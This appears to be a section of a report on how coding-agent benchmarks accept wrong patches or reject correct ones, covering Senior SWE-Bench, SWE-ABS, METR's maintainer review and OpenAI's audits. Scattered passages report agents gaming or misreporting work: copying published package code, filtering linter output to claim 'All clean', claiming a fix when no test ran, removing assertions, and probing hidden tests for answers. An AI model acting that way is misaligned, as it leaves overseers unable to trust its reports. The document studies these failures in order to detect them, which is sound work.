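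A benchmark can avoid this by giving every name the tests use in the instructions, but that takes away much of the design work. If it leaves out a name that the tests require, it rejects valid solutions that use a different one. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) studies such tests and includes 75 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose original tests were too narrow and later needed repair.

Senior SWE-Bench has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, half of them private. Snorkel AI keeps the instructions short, with a median length 31 percent of that in SWE-bench Pro. For feature tasks, it adapts the tests to each solution:

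1. An expert writes testing recipes for the task, which describe what to check without fixing the interface. The agent solving the task never sees them.
2. A validation agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the recipes and the submitted patch. It then writes scripts that carry out the recipes on that particular solution.
3. A language model reviews the scripts and can ask for changes. It can also discard the trial if the tests are invalid or the validation agent seems to be helping the solution pass.
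4. The finished scripts run on several inputs without a language model, and the score depends on which cases pass.

Suppose the task is to add page links to the article list. A recipe might say to open the list with 20, 25 and 0 articles and check that the last page is 2, 3 and 1 respectively. One solution might put the second page at `?page=2` and another at `/page/2`, so the validation agent has to read the patch to find the address, but it takes the expected page numbers from the recipe.

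This reduces the risk that the tests will copy a mistake from the code, which often happens when a model sees a faulty program before writing tests for it. It works only for the cases the recipe covers. If the expert forgot the empty list and the validation agent added it, the agent would have to choose the expected number after seeing the solution.

The tests can also check some things that the instructions leave out. Ehrenberg considers it fair to require practices that the project depends on, such as using its existing login system for a new route, and good practices that have no defensible alternative. For example, if a request could return 20 million items, the solution has to limit or divide the results. The tests may not require arbitrary choices, such as a particular directory name.

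Some checks don't need the validation agent. In the Harbor task, the interface for single-step tasks already exists, so ordinary tests written in advance can check that those tasks still work. The recipes cover the new behaviour, such as whether the steps run in order and whether Harbor combines their results correctly.

### Checking the validation agent

The team first assumed that a strong coding agent could write the tests from a single prompt. According to Ehrenberg, that failed because the agents made many different kinds of mistakes. The talk doesn't list them, but it does mention that a test can wrongly reject a good solution if a helper script assumes a particular route name or data format. To make the process reliable, the team had to improve the recipes, the review step and the handover from the agent to the final scripts.

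Snorkel AI runs the validation process on each feature task three times with the reference solution and three times with an empty solution, which changes nothing. The reference solution must pass all three times. The empty solution should fail consistently, but the published rule rejects a task only if the empty solution's pass^3 score is above zero. Pass^3 counts only a pass on all three trials, so a task could apparently be accepted even if the empty solution passed once or twice.

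Three trials can catch a badly unreliable process but not a moderately unreliable one. If the validation agent wrongly failed the reference solution one time in ten, all three trials would still pass 73 percent of the time. The trials also use the two easiest cases, an empty patch and an expert's solution. Most submissions fall between these, where it is harder to tell a near miss from an unusual but correct design. Snorkel AI says it also tests several reference solutions and has experts review each task, which should help with unusual designs.

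The review step discards fewer than 5 percent of trials. That figure doesn't show how often the remaining tests are wrong, since a reviewer can overlook a bad test. In runs with Claude Opus 4.8, validation added a median of 11 percent to the time and 6 percent to token use.

*SWE-Cycle* (2026), another benchmark with a grading agent that runs code, provides a more direct measurement. Human reviewers sided with the agent in 98.6 percent of 371 cases where it disagreed with a conventional test script. This is good evidence that an agent can correct mistakes in fixed scripts, although the sample leaves out cases where both made the same mistake.

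Tests of behaviour cannot show whether an agent worked out a solution or copied it. Senior SWE-Bench blocks access to GitHub during a run, but agents can still install packages, and Ehrenberg warns that an agent could unpack a project's published package and copy the finished code. Copied code would pass the validation scripts, so someone has to check the agent's trajectory for copying. Snorkel AI excludes runs from the scores when it finds such cheating.

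### Luu's regrading

Senior SWE-Bench reports two success rates. The basic rate counts solutions that pass all the executed tests. The "tasteful" rate counts only those that also meet several standards of code quality. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the tasteful ranking with 39.3 percent, and its basic rate was 61.8 percent.

Language models judge most of these standards by reading the code. They score a solution against a rubric for the task, the project's own practices and an expert's solution. Under a separate rule, a solution fails if it is at least twice as long as the expert's.

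In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu had a coding agent regrade published solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ten times, using the same judge model as the benchmark. The table shows how often the new verdict differed from the official one.

| Verdict | Changed |
|---|---|
| Tasteful overall | 23% |
| Quality compared with the expert's solution | 32% |
| Fit with the project's practices | 5% |
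| Task rubric | 3% |

Nearly all the instability came from the comparison with the expert's solution. The overall verdict changed less often than that comparison did, because a solution that fails another standard is untasteful regardless of how the comparison turns out.

Luu also repeated the grading with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and the number of solutions rated tasteful fell by more than half. That drop is too large to be random variation, so the two judges evidently have different standards. The experiment can't show which is better.

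Under these cut-offs, a few lines can decide whether a solution passes. On one task, GLM-5.2 changed 121 lines where the expert had changed 61, and it would have failed if it had changed one more. On another, the expert replaced a single line, which counts as two changes, so a tasteful solution could have at most three. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote what looked to Luu like the same code, spread over several lines for readability, and failed.

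Luu regraded only the judges' code-quality scores, which the basic rate doesn't use, so these results don't apply to the executed tests. The basic rate may also vary somewhat, because the validation agent writes new scripts for each submission and might write better ones on a second attempt, but Luu didn't measure this.

Luu's figures describe the first version of the benchmark, which ran each model once and used one judge. On 30 July 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) announced three runs per model and a panel of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose scores are averaged. The announcement credits user feedback but doesn't name Luu, so it may not be a reply, though it addresses the same problem. Ehrenberg reports that the panel is more consistent when regrading the same patch and that scores fell by about 4 percent, but gives no new figure for how often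 verdicts change. The cut-offs remain, so a solution scoring near one can still pass on one grading and fail on the next.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 tied for first place in the new ranking. Each had tasteful solutions for 33 tasks, or 34.7 percent, but only 13 of those tasks were the same for all three. Some of that difference must reflect what each model is good at, and some is probably chance in the agents' work and in the judges' verdicts.

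## Wrong fixes that pass the official tests

Developers wrote most of the official tests in SWE-bench to check their own fixes, not to catch every wrong fix an agent might submit. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) shows why the official test accepted one wrong fix.

### A flush in the wrong place

Programs often collect printed text in a buffer, and calling `flush()` sends whatever is waiting to the screen. Django commands print through a wrapper around the real output stream. Riccardi reported in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work* that calling `flush()` on this wrapper had no effect. During a long database migration, the screen showed only "Running migrations:" until the work finished. The wrapper had inherited a `flush()` method that does nothing, according to an earlier ticket in Django's bug tracker.

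Gao gave the bug to two fairly small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2. Simplified, their patches look like this:

```python
# Devstral: make flush() reach the real stream
def flush(self):
    if hasattr(self._out, "flush"):
        self._out.flush()

# Qwen: flush after every write
def write(self, text):
    self._out.write(text)
    self._out.flush()
```

Devstral's patch works like the reference fix. Qwen's leaves `flush()` as broken as before, yet it passes the official test, which comes down to four lines:

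```python
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Here `underlying_flush` is a mock that replaces the real stream's `flush()`, and `.called` is true once anything has called it. With Qwen's patch, the first line already makes it true, because writing "Working..." now flushes the stream. Only the second line exercises the reported bug, and it still does nothing. The third line flushes again, and the assertion passes.

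To expose the fault, a test can clear the mock's record just before the explicit call:

```python
stdout.write('Working...')
underlying_flush.reset_mock()
stdout.flush()
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Now only the call to `flush()` can satisfy the assertion, and Qwen's patch fails. A patch that flushed both during a write and when `flush()` is called would still pass the new test.

Qwen's patch also causes a regression. Django used to accept output objects that can write but have no `flush()` method. With the patch, writing to one of them raises an error.

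| Version | Official test | Test with the reset | Output without `flush()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | fail | fail | works |
| Reference fix | pass | pass | works |
| Devstral's patch | pass | pass | works |
| Qwen's patch | pass | **fail** | **error** |

Repeating Riccardi's migration by hand might not have revealed the problem either, because every write now flushes and the messages would probably have appeared on time. The fault affects code that writes directly to the underlying stream and then calls the wrapper's `flush()`, which still has no effect.

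The table shows that the official test is a fail-to-pass test. Counting flushes wouldn't have distinguished Qwen's patch from the reference fix, because the stream receives two under both. With the reference fix, one comes from the explicit call and the other apparently from Python cleaning up the wrapper when the command ends. A test requiring exactly one flush would have rejected the reference fix too.

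This is one wrong patch for one bug, although Qwen produced it under two sets of instructions. Gao chose tasks suited to studying such failures, so the case shows how a wrong patch can pass but not how often this happens.

### 345 patches that should have failed

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong patches among those that agents had submitted by December 2024 to the public leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. GPT-4o chose where new tests belonged in each project and wrote them. When the reference fix and an agent's patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers checked whether the official tests had been too weak.

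One example is a bug in seaborn, a plotting library, where a function that fits curves couldn't handle missing data. The official test left out values from both `x` and `y`. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. The patch passed the official test but failed a new one in which only `x` had a missing value.

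The researchers found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Some passed because the tests were weak, and others because the program SWE-bench uses to read test results from a log made mistakes. When the entry for one Django test ran over two lines, for example, the program recorded the test's name as "Regression for #9362", which was part of its description. On Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches and a repaired log reader exposed 79, with almost no overlap, so nearly half of the wrong passes there came from misread logs.

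### How SWE-ABS found more

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped to fifth place.

SWE-ABS builds its tests in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 reads the bug report, the reference fix and the official tests, and writes additional tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. An ordinary program finds nearby lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

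In the second stage, GPT-5 looks for flaws in the new tests by writing mutants, which are plausible alternative fixes that pass the official tests but are meant to get something wrong. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether each mutant behaves differently from the reference fix. GPT-5 then adds a test to reject any wrong mutant that passes the new tests, and loosens any test that rejects a correct one.

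A test on 20 articles already runs the only line of `last_page`, so the coverage step adds nothing. But the second stage could produce the tempting fix as a mutant, and GPT-5 would then have to look for an input that exposes it, such as an empty list.

The results for each step fit this example:

| New tests | Tasks where they reject a passing patch | Average fall in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
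| First set | 190 | 10.3 |
| After adding tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 |
| After adding tests against mutants | 251 | 14.6 |

Running more lines made little difference, while the mutants led to rejections on 53 more tasks.

UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, on 10 tasks. The coverage and mutant steps can't explain most of that gap, because the first set of tests from SWE-ABS already led to rejections on 190 tasks. SWE-ABS used a newer model, showed it the reference fix, and let it run and revise its tests. UTBoost's generator worked from the bug report, the project's code and the official tests. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, but the study doesn't separate their effects. In a sample of 50 tasks, the open model GLM-4.7 strengthened as many as GPT-5 did, so GPT-5 itself isn't essential.

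### What the rejected patches got wrong

SWE-ABS examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. It classed 47 as having the wrong logic and 35 as incomplete fixes. Most of the rest mishandled types or boundary cases.

One of the logic errors occurred in a task to correct who sees the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. The button creates a new record, so it should appear to users with permission to add records, but the old code required permission to change them. The agent's patch required both permissions, and the official tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

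In a more debatable case, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The reference fix converts the password with `str()`, but 25 agents' patches didn't. These patches passed the official tests, which used only string passwords, and failed a new test that used a number. A numeric password in a settings file would cause an error, but the task was to change how Django passes the password, and a developer could reasonably assume that passwords are strings.

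Some rejections came from bad tests. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 where the tests required something specific to the reference fix. In one, the bug was that pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The reference fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, so a new test required at most 42, even though the bug report set no limit.

The researchers corrected these tests by hand before calculating the 19.8 percent. Without the 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15 percent of the total. Both figures are accurate only if the researchers found all the unfair tests. They support the claim that many passing patches are wrong, but the exact share is less certain.

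### What maintainers would merge

In real projects, a maintainer also reads a patch before merging it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this step in March 2026. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents used five models, and most of the patches had passed the official tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes.

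Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, which turns a rate of 34 percent into a score of 50. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

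METR didn't tell the reviewers which patches came from AI. It removed leftover debugging files and asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the agents.

Reviewers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, but rejected others over style or the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models. To see whether minor complaints explained the gap, METR also counted every patch that a reviewer considered more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. The scores were still about half of those from the automated grader, so small flaws in nearly acceptable patches can't explain most of the gap.

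The comparison with human developers is uneven because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while developers usually revise a patch after review. The reviewers also couldn't run the project's automated checks, and they may have recognised human patches that were already part of the project. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for current models. METR doesn't claim that agents can't produce mergeable patches, and expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems.

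The 68 percent baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 54 to 80 percent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But without the adjustment, the gap would be larger, at 35 points.

### Tests that reject correct patches

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the official tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the grader had rejected a valid patch. Two audits by OpenAI suggest that the official tests are unfair much more often than this.

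For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4 percent of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

The most common fault, found in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description, so a solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start.

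In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, a change to SymPy had fixed three bugs in one function, but the benchmark's description mentioned only the third. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit. Even this minimum is higher than the 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI had estimated. METR's result is easier to reconcile with the audit, because METR's 27 tasks weren't a random sample and an agent can submit a wrong patch even when the test is also unfair.

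A model can also pass unfair tests by remembering the answer. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. A model without that knowledge could write an equally good solution and fail.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. In one review, agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken.

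| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in detail | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by a filter |
| Tasks judged broken | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of the whole benchmark | at least 16% | 27% or 34% |

On Pro, "broken" covers tests that are too weak or too strict, and descriptions that omit a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review.

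A broken task can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. The best models' pass rate on Pro had reached 80.3 percent. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed weak tests with an incomplete fix, or passed strict tests by guessing or remembering a detail they required.

### Why stricter tests can make this worse

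Adding tests can catch more wrong patches, but each new assertion can also reject a correct one, because a patch has to pass every test. If each new assertion had a 2 percent chance of rejecting a given correct patch, independently of the others, ten of them would reject about 18 percent of correct patches. The benchmark score falls whether new tests reject correct patches or wrong ones, so a lower score doesn't show that the tests have improved.

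The way new tests get their expected values adds to the risk. In SWE-ABS, GPT-5 wrote its tests on code that already contained the reference fix. If a test failed, GPT-5's instructions were to "adjust the inputs or expected outputs". This keeps the tests consistent with the reference fix, but it can also turn the fix's arbitrary choices into requirements.

With `last_page`, a model testing unusual inputs might try −5 articles. The full fix, `max(1, math.ceil(total / size))`, returns 1, so the model writes `assert last_page(-5, 10) == 1`. Another correct patch might raise an error for a negative count, which is at least as sensible. That patch would fail the new test, even though the bug report doesn't cover negative counts.

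The two studies of Pro differ widely on how common weak tests are. *SWE-ABS* also strengthened tests for 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and its new tests rejected a previously accepted patch on 97 of them, or 65 percent. OpenAI's engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in less than a tenth of the benchmark. Part of the difference is in how they counted, since SWE-ABS counts a task if even one patch is rejected, while the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks. But the SWE-ABS researchers report checking the new tests by hand only for Verified, where about a tenth of the tasks had unfair ones, so some of the rejections on Pro may be mistakes.

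A stricter test is safest when its requirement comes from the task. Gao's reset makes the flush test stricter, but the test checks only that `flush()` works, which is what Riccardi asked for. The 42-character limit, however, came only from the reference fix. Graders that adapt their tests to each solution can handle a different function name or web address, but someone still has to decide which behaviour the task requires.

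## An evaluation that would catch these failures

Both official tests and an agent's own tests can accept a wrong fix or reject a correct one, so an evaluation needs several kinds of check. The table pairs failures from the earlier cases with a check that would expose each one.

| What went wrong | Why it looked right | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex filmed a bug in a page built to show it | The video came from running code | A log of what the run loaded |
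| An agent filtered a linter's output and reported "All clean" | The remaining line contained no error | A log with the full output and exit code |
| Agents edited code whose bug was already fixed | The bug report described a real bug | The reported steps, run on the old code |
| A reader judged two Django date patches equivalent | Both formulas seemed to give 76 | The test, run on the new code |
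| A Zstd test used a palindrome | The decoder returned the right bits | A mutant that reverses the reading order |
| None of 154 tests submitted a post through the app's interface | The suite covered many other features | A mutant that disables the submit button |
| A test searched the source for `math.ceil` | It failed before the fix and passed after it | A correct rewrite without `math.ceil` |
| A test expected an empty list to have no pages | The number matched the agent's patch | A correct fix, which the test rejects |
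| Qwen's patch left `flush()` broken | The official test passed | A held-out test that isolates the call |
| An agent could copy a project's published code | The copied code works | A review of the trajectory |

### A log of every run

The program surrounding the model executes every command, so it can keep a log that the agent can't edit. An entry for a test run might look like this:

```text
command      pytest test_pagination.py
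exit code    0
tests        3 passed, 0 skipped
source       4f9a1c...
```

The exit code is the number a command returns when it ends, and 0 normally means success. The last line is a digest, a short code computed from the contents of the source files, and it changes if anyone edits a single character. If an agent tests `last_page`, edits it again and then reports that the tests pass, the digest in the log won't match the digest of the code it submitted.

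Gao applied this rule in the experiments with Qwen and Devstral. A repair counted as supported only if the latest run of each required test had passed and was recorded with the digest of the final code. Gao recorded "unknown" when a run crashed before it reached the test. In one case, Devstral edited a Django function that the test runner calls on startup, and the new code used a name that had not been imported. Neither required test ran, but the agent still reported that the bug was fixed. When Gao restored the original function during startup only, both tests ran and failed.

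The log also has to record the test command's exit code. If an agent shortens the output with `pytest | tail -5`, the shell by default returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even when tests fail. Skipped tests need a separate count. When Yin and colleagues assembled VerifierBench, they dropped 35 tasks because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a stricter system that uses digests to link each claim in an agent's answer to its evidence, the run behind it and the version of the source. If someone attaches a genuine record to a different claim, that claim fails the check.

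Even an accurate log can record a run of something other than the application. In the case of Codex's video, a reviewer would be able to see this only if the log listed the files that the browser loaded.

Whoever sets up such a safeguard should test it too. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool for rebuilding old applications that included a script meant to block edits that broke one of its testing rules. The script crashed on every call, and the crash let the edits through, so no released version enforced the rule until 22 September 2026. Trying one forbidden edit would have revealed the problem.

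### Running the tests on the old and the new code

The evaluator next runs the agent's tests on clean copies of the old and new code. At least one test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. If all the tests pass on the old code, either the bug is already gone or the tests miss it.

The reason a test fails on the old code also matters. Suppose an agent adds a helper function called `page_count` and writes a test for it. The test crashes on the old code because `page_count` doesn't exist there, regardless of what number the new helper returns. The evaluator should therefore look for a failed assertion or, if the bug is itself a crash, the same error as in the bug report.

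### Mutants

A test that passes this check may still cover only one input. Mutation testing measures how much more the test covers. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of copies that make a test fail.

The table shows four mutants of the full fix, `max(1, math.ceil(total / size))`, and what each returns for three inputs. The right answers are in the column headings.

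| Mutant | (20, 10) → 2 | (25, 10) → 3 | (0, 10) → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `max(1, math.floor(total / size))` | 2 | **2** | 1 |
| `max(0, math.ceil(total / size))` | 2 | 3 | **0** |
| `max(1, math.ceil(total / size) + 1)` | **3** | **4** | 1 |
| `max(1, math.ceil(size / total))` | **1** | **1** | **crash** |

(Bold marks a wrong answer.)

The test `last_page(20, 10) == 2` catches the last two of the four mutants, so its score is 50 percent. A test with 25 articles catches the first mutant, and a test with an empty list catches the second, which behaves like the tempting fix. The weaker assertion `last_page(20, 10) > 0` runs the same line of code but catches none. A surviving mutant also shows which test is missing. For example, if the `max(0, ...)` mutant survives, the tests never checked an empty list.

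Pasternak and colleagues created their mutants automatically by flipping comparisons, swapping plus and minus signs, and changing numbers. When they replaced every function body with a stub that does nothing, an average of 8.1 percent of Codex's tests, 12.3 percent of Cursor's, and 13.5 percent of Claude Code's still passed, compared with 10.7 percent of human-written tests.

### Testing a program from its specification

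Mutants can also show how well an agent tests a program it has never seen. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs and asked for a complete set of tests for each. The programs had an average of 74 mutants each, and every mutant was designed to break a single requirement. Before counting the mutants caught, the benchmark removed every generated test that failed on the correct program, because a test that always fails, such as `assert False`, would otherwise catch every mutant. In a separate task, the same models wrote the programs from the same specifications.

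| Model | Mutants caught | Generated tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests that the model's own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

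Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they can't verify. The figures support a weaker claim, because the first and last columns measure different things. The researchers deliberately chose mutants that are hard to catch, and 73 percent fail exactly one reference test, although the median program has 679. An ordinary bug might break many tests at once, so a score of 55.5 percent doesn't mean Opus 5 would miss almost half of real bugs.

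When the agents missed a mutant, though, they tended to run the affected feature with a test too weak to expose the fault. The code-search program ast-grep can search several files in one command, and one mutant made it ignore every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol missed this mutant because it tested the command with only one file. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5 requested that script but checked only that it was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed.

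Not knowing the right answers explains little of this. When Sol could also run the correct program, the share of its tests that passed on that program rose to 98.4 percent, but it caught only 38.1 percent of the mutants. Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain, while Opus 5 wrote almost as many as they do. Combining tests from several agents added little. The tests from Opus 5, Sol and Gemini together caught 59 percent of all the mutants, compared with 54 percent for Opus 5 alone.

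A mutant can be unfairly narrow. If a version of `last_page` gives a wrong answer only when `total` is exactly 20, a good test on 30 articles will miss it. To avoid this, the researchers told the agent that wrote the mutants to change the underlying logic, and they removed the narrow mutants they found. For comparison, they also had mutants written without that instruction, and one failed only for the exact domain names in a reference test.

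### When a perfect mutation score means nothing

Suppose an agent saves a copy of the repaired file and writes this test:

```python
def test_pagination_file():
    stored = Path("expected/pagination.py").read_text()
    assert Path("pagination.py").read_text() == stored
```

The test fails on the original code and passes on the repaired code. If the tool writes the mutants to disk, the test also catches all four, because each one changes the file. Its mutation score is then 100 percent, even though it never calls `last_page`.

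To expose it, the evaluator has to rewrite the code without changing its behaviour. For example, `max(1, (total + size - 1) // size)` returns the same page counts as the full fix. The table compares four tests on each kind of check.

| Test | Old code | Full fix | Mutants caught | Correct rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 articles | fail | pass | 2 of 4 | pass |
| 20, 25 and 0 articles | fail | pass | 4 of 4 | pass |
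| `"math.ceil" in source` | fail | pass | 1 of 4 | **fail** |
| File matches stored copy | fail | pass | 4 of 4 | **fail** |

(Bold marks a wrong verdict.)

The simplest rewrite adds a comment, which makes the stored-copy test fail. The `math.ceil` test still passes, so the evaluator also needs a version with different arithmetic, which another agent can write from the bug report. The evaluator can then run both versions on many inputs and ask a person to look at any difference in output.

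### Correct solutions that graders reject

VerifierBench uses such rewrites in its scoring. Its 222 tasks include 47 code repairs, and the rest ask an agent to make the right tool calls or to change something in a simulated application. Yin and colleagues run each agent's grading program on 4,993 hidden solutions. These include 1,344 correct variations on the reference solutions, 798 attempts to trick the grader, and ordinary mistakes.

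The score is the percentage of correct solutions accepted plus the percentage of wrong ones rejected, minus 100. A grader that accepts or rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. Among 19 models run in the same agent program, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 62.1. Its graders rejected 94.6 percent of wrong solutions but accepted only 67.4 percent of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher, 66.2, when run in Claude Code.

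Most of the wrong rejections came from graders that accepted nothing. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 graders rejected every solution, and they accounted for more than 93 percent of the wrong rejections. Running such a grader on one solution known to be correct would have exposed the fault.

In one banking task, the agent wrote a list of permitted operations and left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed. Its grader rejected all nine correct solutions. The agent had tried the grader on one of its own solutions, but that solution didn't use the lookup and never passed either. By then the agent had used up its 20 permitted runs in the environment. In one agent program, Astra used up all its runs on 77 of 127 tasks with more reasoning effort, up from 4 with less. An agent should therefore save a few runs for its finished tests.

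### Tests that follow the wrong implementation

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow a written requirement or the existing code. Each of the 291 tasks gives the agent one requirement, a Python project and a working implementation. The agent writes checks and inputs to run them on. The researchers then run the checks on the working implementation, on a version that breaks the requirement but passes the official tests, and on alternative implementations that still satisfy the requirement.

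| Agent | Catches the broken version | Rejects a version that meets the requirement | Right on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

A study that measured only the first column would put Sol well ahead of GLM-5.3, but they are about equal once wrong rejections count.

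Some of those rejections may be useful in practice, because each alternative breaks another requirement of the same feature. Suppose the requirement being checked is that a full last page doesn't add an empty one. The tempting fix meets that requirement but fails on an empty list. If a check also tried an empty list and rejected the fix, the rejection would count as a false alarm even though the check had found a real bug. On a subset of 100 tasks, the agents' checks rejected the fully correct implementation on 0 to 15 percent of tasks, while the total false-alarm rate was 12 to 23 percent.

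A second experiment on those 100 tasks gives stronger evidence that agents rely on the code. This time the agents saw the broken version as the example, without being told whether it was right. Opus 5 caught the broken version on 33 percent of tasks, down from 66, and rejected the correct implementation on 31 percent, up from 4. Sol still caught the broken version on 78 percent, down from 83, but rejected the correct implementation on 29 percent, up from 4. An agent that tests its own faulty patch is in a similar position, because the code it sees is also broken.

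### Held-out tests and restored files

Held-out tests can check requirements that an agent's own tests missed, but only if the agent can't alter them. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, use a strict procedure for SWE-bench. After the agent has stopped, the grader does the following:

1. It restores every existing file that the official tests will change, which discards the agent's edits to those files.
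2. It deletes any file the agent created under a name that the official tests need.
3. It adds the official tests. If the agent's files still get in the way, the attempt fails.
4. It asks the test runner to list the tests it can find. If there are none, the attempt fails.
5. It runs the tests.

If an agent had changed the expected value in an existing test of `last_page` from 2 to 3, the first step would undo the change. Edits to tests are common and usually have an innocent explanation. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the task asked for new tests. They also removed 101 assertion lines. No agent's version passed its own tests while failing the project's original ones.

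Besides restoring the test files, the grader should control other files that affect the test run. In a Python project, for example, `conftest.py` can change how pytest behaves or make it skip tests.

An agent that can run hidden tests can also learn from them without opening them. In Fawcett's experiments, a failing hidden test could print the expected answer. For `last_page`, the message `assert 3 == 2` would reveal that answer. Fawcett fixed that leak by giving agents the missing information, but they could still run the hidden tests, and did so two to five times afterwards.

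Agents can score far higher on visible tests than on hidden ones. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, with two example cases for each. Among the agents built from scratch, those that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. The hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out, so the drop doesn't mean that the builders always tailored their work to the examples. But it does show that passing two examples is weak evidence that an agent meets the rest of its specification.

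The hidden tests also need review. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, used AI judges to inspect patches and had people examine the cases where the judges and the tests disagreed. As a result, the benchmark added tests for incomplete repairs and replaced checks that assumed a fix would have the same structure as the reference patch.

### Reviewing the trajectory

Even when the final patch passes every test, the trajectory can show that the agent never checked it. Some signs of this take no judgement to detect, so a program can flag a run if the agent never tried to trigger the bug before its first edit, or if its last edit came after its last test.

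*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's whole run. The program labels each action as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. For each task, it merges the steps from several successful runs into a map, leaving out the run it is about to score. Scores range from 0 to 100. Half of the score depends on how much of a route in that map the agent covered and whether its work progressed in a sensible order. The researchers call a successful run "lucky" if it scores below 47.

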